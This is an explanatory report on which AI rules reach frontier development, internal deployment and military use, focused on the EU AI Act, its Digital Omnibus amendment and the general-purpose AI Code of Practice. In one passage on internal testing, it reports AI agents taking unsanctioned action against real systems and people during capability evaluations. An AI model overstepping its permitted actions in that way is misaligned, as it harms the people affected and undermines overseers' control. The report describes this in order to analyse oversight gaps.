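# Which AI rules reach frontier development, cross-border deployment and military use

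## The kinds of AI rules and how to tell what they reach

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, executive orders, codes, contract terms and public promises through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Each of these is an "instrument", whether or not a court could enforce it. The best-known instruments are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, California's law on the most capable models dates from September 2025, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026.

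An instrument *reaches* an activity only if it places a duty on those engaged in it that someone can check and enforce. An instrument that mentions an activity without creating a duty does not reach it, nor does one that creates a duty nobody can check, so a long list of instruments can still govern very little. Three activities that carry much of the risk are hard to reach: the development and internal testing of frontier models (the most capable general models of their time), deployment across borders, and military use. Frontier development happens inside companies, out of public view. A foreign provider may have no office in the country where people use its model, and armed forces usually get an exemption.

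### Three families of instrument

A risk classification sorts AI systems by intended use or capability and puts heavier duties on the higher-risk classes. The EU's AI Act is the standard example. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and real cases, summarizes the Act as banning a few uses such as social scoring, setting strict obligations for systems used in areas like employment and law enforcement, and requiring transparency from chatbots. So a hiring tool and a customer-service chatbot can carry different duties even if they run on the same model.

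A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish or report information, but not to reach a set level of safety. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework, which is their own plan for judging and limiting severe risks from their models.

A voluntary code is a set of public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the six companies in the White House accord promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

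Real instruments mix these types. The AI Act has disclosure duties, risk classes and separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The EU's Code of Practice for these models is voluntary, but it sets out how companies that sign it can comply with binding law.

The family name is also a poor guide to legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil. It reviews their rules provision by provision for duties to assess large-scale risk, evaluate models, respect prohibitions and report serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of those four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in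 binding law. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models are built, so the figure describes only jurisdictions that receive frontier models from elsewhere.

### From training to release

Rules attach to different points in the life of a model, and it helps to know the sequence.

In training, a developer runs large amounts of text through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Lawmakers often measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because a developer can estimate that number before the run begins. Above 10^25 operations, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.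 California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26, ten times higher. The EU would therefore presume that a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while California's definition would not cover it.

A compute threshold can miss a very capable model once developers learn to train more efficiently. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief architect of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed in a post on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest models may still have exceeded California's threshold, so the disclosure does not put Anthropic outside the state's law.

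Internal testing happens alongside this, with staff and invited outsiders probing the model for dangerous abilities. These tests can themselves do harm, though lawmakers have tended to treat them as something that happens before there is anything to regulate. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

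Internal deployment means that the developer uses the model for work inside its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and generating value. For example, the model may be writing the company's code or running its experiments. It often has fewer safeguards than the version customers will get. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let an internal system change code or launch training runs.

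Internal deployment can last a long time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that a company could keep a model to itself permanently. The same commentary cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, whose snapshots went into provisional internal use while late-stage training continued. Because the stages overlap, it will be hard to determine when a rule applies if it assumes that training, testing and deployment happen in strict order.

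In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that ended with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model scored markedly higher on general capability than the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders learned of it because the company chose to tell them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems are increasingly used to build their own successors and acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

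Developers usually release a model by offering online access through a chat window or an API (a connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model). The parameters stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Release also gives regulators information about the model through user complaints, researchers' tests and news stories.

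A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its trained parameters. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot see most of this use and cannot recall the copies.

### Six questions for any instrument

The same six questions work for a statute, a treaty or a company's promise:

1. What triggers it?
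2. Whom does it bind?
3. What does it demand?
4. Who checks?
5. What does a breach cost?
6. What does it exclude?

A trigger is the event that switches a duty on, such as training above a compute threshold, releasing a model or selling it in a territory. An important trigger under EU law is "placing on the market", which means first making a model or system available in the Union in the course of business. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act also covers a model that never leaves the company, with respectable arguments on both sides. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California and New York both required developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defined the word. Dates are also triggers, because a law can be in force while some of its duties are not. *An Evaluation Framework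 for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that the EU has already revised the timetable for several of its high-risk obligations.

AI rules differ in whether they bind the company that builds a model or those further down the supply chain. Schwab and colleagues found that duties in their sample mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, online platforms and firms already supervised by a regulator for other reasons. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. This is a serious limitation because a model's dangerous abilities are settled in training and carry over to every product built on it. A hospital or bank that buys access can do little about them.

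AI rules may require a company to publish a document, run tests, or withhold a model that fails those tests. How much detail the company must hand over also matters. For example, California and New York require quarterly reports on internal use that summarize risk assessments without the underlying data.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators checking AI companies. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law and then compels it to disclose information. When a model is used only internally, the regulator needs facts such as how much computation the model used and what it can do to show that the law applies, but has no power to demand those facts until it does. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Even a well-informed checker may lack the power to act on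 what it finds, as did almost all the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped.

A breach can lead to a fine, a blocked release, a lost contract or just bad publicity. Bad publicity can matter, but it depends on someone finding out about the breach.

Exclusions often appear far from a law's main provisions and can override them. The AI Act exempts AI that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, as well as systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Other countries have similar military exemptions. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their mapping because governments often do not publish defence rules, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

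### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Fresno trains a large general model using 2 × 10^26 operations. For the next nine months, its engineers use the model to write code and design experiments for the next one. The laboratory then sells API access to customers in France and Germany. A year later, it publishes the weights of a smaller version, which took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Finally, it licenses the full model to a defence ministry.

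The Fresno laboratory is fictional, but each step has counterparts in the industry. The six questions give different results at each step. A duty triggered by training computation applies from the start, because the large model is over both thresholds. A duty triggered only by a sale in Europe begins after the nine months in which the model had the widest permissions and the fewest outside observers. The small model is below both thresholds, and once its weights are public, someone who misuses it may live in a country where the laboratory has never done business. The word "exclusively" in the European exemption matters for the ministry's licence, because the laboratory is selling the same underlying model to civilians.

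### What a count of texts can measure

Several researchers have tried to judge AI governance as a whole by scoring documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 prominent instruments on how they address each of 29 kinds of risk. The instruments include the AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a statement on AI safety that governments signed in 2023) and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An instrument gets 0 if it does not mention the risk, 1 if it acknowledges the risk without operative provisions, 2 if it contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices, and 3 if its provisions are backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

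The resulting 609 scores average 0.64, which is below "mentioned". Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight broad domains. Of the resulting 168 cells, 58 percent scored 0 and 30 percent scored 1. Only 2 percent, or three or four cells, scored 3, and nearly all of those were for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Coverage was highest for alignment and control (roughly, the risk that AI systems escape human direction), at 1.04, and lowest for economic risks, at 0.30.

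The low average is weaker evidence of poor coverage than it seems, because specialised documents lower it when they leave out risks they aren't meant to address. A company's plan for testing its models, for example, isn't meant to regulate the labour market. Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal. Three declarations that each mention a risk average 1.0, and so do one enforceable law and two documents that don't mention the risk, though the law may be enough on its own.

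Franklin's comparison between instruments is more informative. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control, where the AI Act scored 1.3, and 2.3 on security and conflict, where the Act scored 0.5. The most detailed provisions on frontier risks were in documents that companies wrote for themselves, but no voluntary instrument scored a 3 in any category.

The rubric's deeper limitation is that it measures wording. Franklin acknowledges this, describing a 3 as a reflection of "intent as opposed to efficacy". A statute with penalties scores 3 even if no regulator ever opens a case, while a detailed promise without audits or penalties scores 2 even if every signatory keeps it. Larger datasets have the same problem. For its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model check about 1,000 governance documents for mentions of any of ten technical terms, which produces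 a good index of vocabulary. Showing whether an instrument changes anything requires evidence about conduct, such as what a company did before and after a duty applied, or what a regulator did when someone broke it.

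## The EU's risk classes for AI systems

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what their makers intend them for. A system here is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the model inside it is one component. The "provider" is the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. The "deployer" is whoever uses it professionally. For example, a software firm may be the provider of a hiring program and a supermarket chain its deployer.

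The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page draws the scheme as a pyramid with four levels. At the top are nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, some of them with exceptions:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
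- recognising emotions at work or school
- using biometrics to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places

The European Parliament and Council added the ninth prohibition through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The prohibition covers "nudification" apps and the generation of child sexual abuse material, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

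High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have many duties. The next class down is systems with disclosure duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. High-risk systems can have disclosure duties too, so the pyramid is slightly misleading. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is almost unregulated. Providers and deployers of these systems must support AI literacy among their staff, but since the amendment they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

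### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk class through product-safety law or through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act.

The product route has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. These laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it complies with the rules.

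A component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples from home heating. A program that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance to save energy counts if a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, even though safety isn't its purpose. A program that sets heating schedules around the household's habits doesn't count, because the worst result is a cold house or a high bill.

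Annex III covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services, such as public benefits, credit and insurance
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use on that area's exhaustive list. For instance, a program that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that scores only companies is not. The Commission can add uses by secondary legislation, but until it does, a dangerous use that was left out is not high-risk under these lists.

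An AI system stays in the same risk class even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the system's purpose, and that human oversight is already a requirement for high-risk systems.

A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class by showing that it poses no significant risk because it does at least one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a human has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability or performance at work. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into modules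 that look harmless, because the Commission would treat the combination as a single system. It extends this to groups of AI agents working together towards a high-risk purpose.

The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning, give the documentation to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so outsiders can now see which condition a provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies.

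### What providers and deployers must do

The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse
- check training and test data for quality, gaps and bias
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
- design the system to keep logs and to let a person oversee and stop it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
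- run a quality-management system
- complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules
- register most Annex III systems in the EU database
- monitor the system after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents

Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a conformity assessment by an outside assessor. Providers in the other seven areas assess their own systems, and a national authority may review those assessments later.

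Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system helps make a decision about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score individuals' credit, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

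Fines for breaking these duties go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for prohibited practices are €35 million and 7 percent. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case.

### Four systems, classified

A program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The exception for limited tasks does not apply, because ranking people on their work history is profiling. If the program also inferred nervousness from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply.

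An AI component that sets the dose in an insulin pump is high-risk by the product route because a wrong dose could kill the patient and EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess such pumps. A component in the same pump that only remembers the user's preferred screen layout would not be a safety component. The AI Act's duties for the dosing component start in August 2028, but medical device law already applies to the pump. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where AI Act duties may be limited because product law gives equivalent protection, so the manufacturer's duties are not yet settled.

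A general chatbot is subject to at least disclosure duties, and whether it is also high-risk depends on how its provider describes it. The European Commission's draft guidelines class a system as high-risk if it is marketed as useful for almost anything, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its terms, advertising and documentation. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the chatbot screening CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

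If the chatbot's provider excludes these uses and an employer ranks applicants with it anyway, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then has all the duties of such a provider, including duties about training data it has never seen. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but the Act waives this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The wording that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class can therefore also remove the duty to help the employer.

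The fourth system is a coding agent that writes software and runs experiments inside an AI laboratory. It is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list writing code and the agent is not part of a regulated product. The Act may not even apply to it, because there is an exemption for scientific research and an exclusion for any research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment left both in place. The agent could still be covered, because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use in the Union. Even then, it would have disclosure duties at most. It would become high-risk if the laboratory also used it for something Annex III lists, such as evaluating its engineers' performance.

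Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use rather than its capability. A hiring tool would be high-risk whether it ran on the same model as a coding agent or on a small one trained on a few thousand CVs. The coding agent would not be high-risk even if it were the most capable system in the world and had permission to change the code that trains its successor.

Sorting systems by intended use is sensible when the concern is an unfair rejection or a wrongly refused benefit, because the harm to the applicant doesn't depend on how capable the software was. It is poorly suited to concerns about an ability such as finding security flaws, which a general model has regardless of the use its provider states. The risk classes therefore don't apply to frontier development unless a laboratory uses its model for a listed purpose.

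### The Digital Omnibus

The Act was due to apply in stages, with the high-risk duties for Annex III systems starting in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties a few days before they were due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New prohibition on intimate and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
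| Disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Sources differ on when lawmakers adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, where EU law is formally published, records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

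The delay has a larger effect than the new dates suggest, because systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, one unit sold before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A CV-ranking program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The original Act had the same exemption with an August 2026 cut-off, so the amendment extends the exemption to products released over another sixteen months.

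Machinery left the main scheme altogether. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

Other changes made the Act stricter. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, gained sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many well-known chatbots. It can demand information, order access to a system, inspect business premises in the EU and impose fines.

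The new prohibition is also unusual because it does not depend only on the provider's intent. A company may not market an image generator if the generator's design or capabilities make the banned material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks adequate safeguards. This is close to a capability test, although the law otherwise classifies systems by use. The ban still applies only late in a system's life, and the recitals (the explanatory text before a law's articles) state that it should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability.

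### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply detail that the law leaves out, such as how accurate a CV-ranking program must be when the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, turning general duties into specific procedures and tests. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has listed in the Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

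The standards for high-risk AI systems are behind schedule, according to the European Parliament timeline. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It helps a company organise its procedures and records, but most of the technical requirements still have no standard.

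Providers can comply without standards, but doing so is harder and, for some products, more expensive. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still assess it only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor.

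### Whether the delay was justified

The lawmakers mainly argued that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. They wrote in the recitals that starting on the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than was justified. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Philip Haynes describes a broader economic argument in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written for a research project. He recounts that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI, and that large technology companies lobbied for more time.

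The lack of standards is a weaker reason for postponement than it seems, because standards are voluntary and the Act could legally apply without them, as Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*. The Act does need an enforcement structure in each member state, and Caroli considers governments' delays in setting these up the more substantial factor. This is awkward for the case for postponement, because the same governments approved the postponement in the Council. The amendment also sets fixed dates, so if the standards or authorities are late again, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027 unless lawmakers grant another delay.

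Civil-society groups saw the amendment as a retreat. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, argues that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening it before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. The longer exemption for older systems and the less detailed database entries support this view, but the new prohibition and the AI Office's powers count against it. "Retreat" therefore describes the high-risk rules better than the whole amendment.

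By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment did little about this beyond delaying the requirements. The amendment's text largely supports the second point. It simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and may spare some products duplicate duties, but a large firm selling a hiring tool in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements as before. It is hard to judge yet whether those requirements are excessive, because no provider has had to comply with them.

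Other critics object to the way the amendment was made. Jean Monnet Saar published a critique of the proposal as piecemeal technical changes that even scholars of the field find difficult to interpret. The rules may also change again before they apply. The Delors Centre notes that the Commission plans to review the combined effect of EU digital laws in a wider "digital fitness check" in the first quarter of 2027, months before the Annex III duties are due to begin.

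## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and their Code of Practice

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not its rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use the models for. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed this out while the amendment was still being negotiated. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

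### Duties on every provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, so the Commission's guidelines add a compute threshold. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, and the threshold is only an indication. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm commentary, gives the example of a speech-transcription model, which stays outside the definition even above 10^23 operations because it does one narrow job.

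Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and hand it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

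The summary of training data must follow a template from the AI Office. According to the law firm Steptoe, a provider must name its main datasets and describe what it scraped from the internet, including the top domain names. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of Article 53, but not if they carry systemic risk.

The four duties concern documents and copyright, so a provider could fulfil them all with a dangerous model. The safety duties are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack. Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, as the text in Mishcon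 de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pretraining run. The duties therefore also apply before release, although lawyers dispute whether they cover a model the developer never releases.

### The 10^25 presumption and how to contest it

Legally, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 presumption is a shortcut for identifying such models. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

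A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold, or once it can foresee that the model will. Companies plan how much computing power they will use in advance, so under the guidelines they are expected to estimate the total before a large training run and to notify then if the estimate is over 10^25 floating-point operations. The regulator therefore learns about a frontier model early, instead of finding out when the product launches.

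The provider can contest the presumption by submitting evidence that the model lacks such capabilities, and it bears the burden of proof. For example, a company might have used 2 × 10^25 operations to train an inefficient model that scores far below the leading ones. The Commission decides, and the Article 55 duties continue to apply if it rejects the argument.

Providers may use this procedure often. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. But in a statement published with the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement it and to set up a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption.

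A company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on these duties. As a rough test, the guidelines treat a change as significant if it uses more than one third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means retraining with more than 10^25, which few customers could afford. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

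### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a provider to assess systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice sets out a method. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 1 August.

The Code's transparency chapter is mostly a form that signatories fill in for each model and keep up to date. They give the relevant parts to the AI Office or to companies building on the model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to collect only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web, respect machine-readable signals that a rightsholder has opted out, and provide a contact point for complaints. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

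The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it is much longer than the other chapters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

A signatory must first write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk for each danger, sets out the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when the signatory will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. At least once a year, the signatory reviews the framework and any failures to follow it.

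Risk assessment continues through the model's life. During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a certain amount of training or a widening of access inside the company. A full assessment is due at least before the model goes on the market. It has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.
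2. Analyse each one by testing the model, working through scenarios and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for things like tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again.

Signatories to the Code promise to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they find the risks acceptable. This commitment is stronger than most of the Act's requirements, since it could stop a training run. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable risk tiers and justify them, but two signatories could set different limits for the same danger and both comply with the Code.

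The company puts the results in a model report, which it must normally send to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report contains the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The company must describe how it has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. It can redact the report only where national security law requires redaction. For its most capable models, the company normally sends an update every six months.

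After a model's release, signatories must also generally give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

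If a model is involved in a serious incident, even indirectly, the signatory has a fixed number of days to send a first report:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
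| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

The chapter also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk, and it separates four jobs. In the model arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and executives such as the head of research own the risks. An executive who does not also run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the owners manage those risks, and internal audit assures the board that the arrangements work. This part of the Code was apparently hard to interpret, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis and checklist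 on it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories also promise a "healthy risk culture", but the chapter mentions protection for staff who report risks to the authorities only as an example of what that might include.

Suppose the invented Fresno laboratory had signed the Code. Its large model was far above the EU threshold, so it would normally notify the Commission before training ended and have a framework in place soon afterwards. It would continue lighter tests throughout the nine months when only its engineers used the model, but the full assessment and the model report would not be due until the European launch. The AI Office would learn in detail how the laboratory had used the model to build its successor only after that work was finished.

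### Who signed, and what signing changes

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page now has 21 names, down from 28 in an earlier version, and includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The companies no longer listed are lesser-known ones such as Lawise and Accexible, so the change matters little for frontier models.

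xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. No Chinese company was on the first list, and the current one still lacks DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

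Signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. According to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, as the standards for high-risk systems do, but the Code does not.

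Steptoe describes adherence to the Code as useful but not definitive proof of compliance, so the Commission could still conclude that a company following it has broken the law. The Commission promises signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they showed compliance in other ways.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to:

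- demand documents and information
- demand access to a model and evaluate it
- order a provider to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says a company can also be fined for refusing an information request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation, even if nothing is wrong with the model itself.

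The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, along with every level of access the provider gives its own employees. They can make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see how they test the model. In urgent cases, if they find an apparent breach on first examination, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before it can be fined.

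On paper, the Commission's position is closer to a nuclear inspector's than that of most AI regulators, though it has to request access each time and has no standing presence in the laboratories. It also prefers persuasion. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of Commission guidance, describes technical dialogue with companies as the Commission's first choice and states that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

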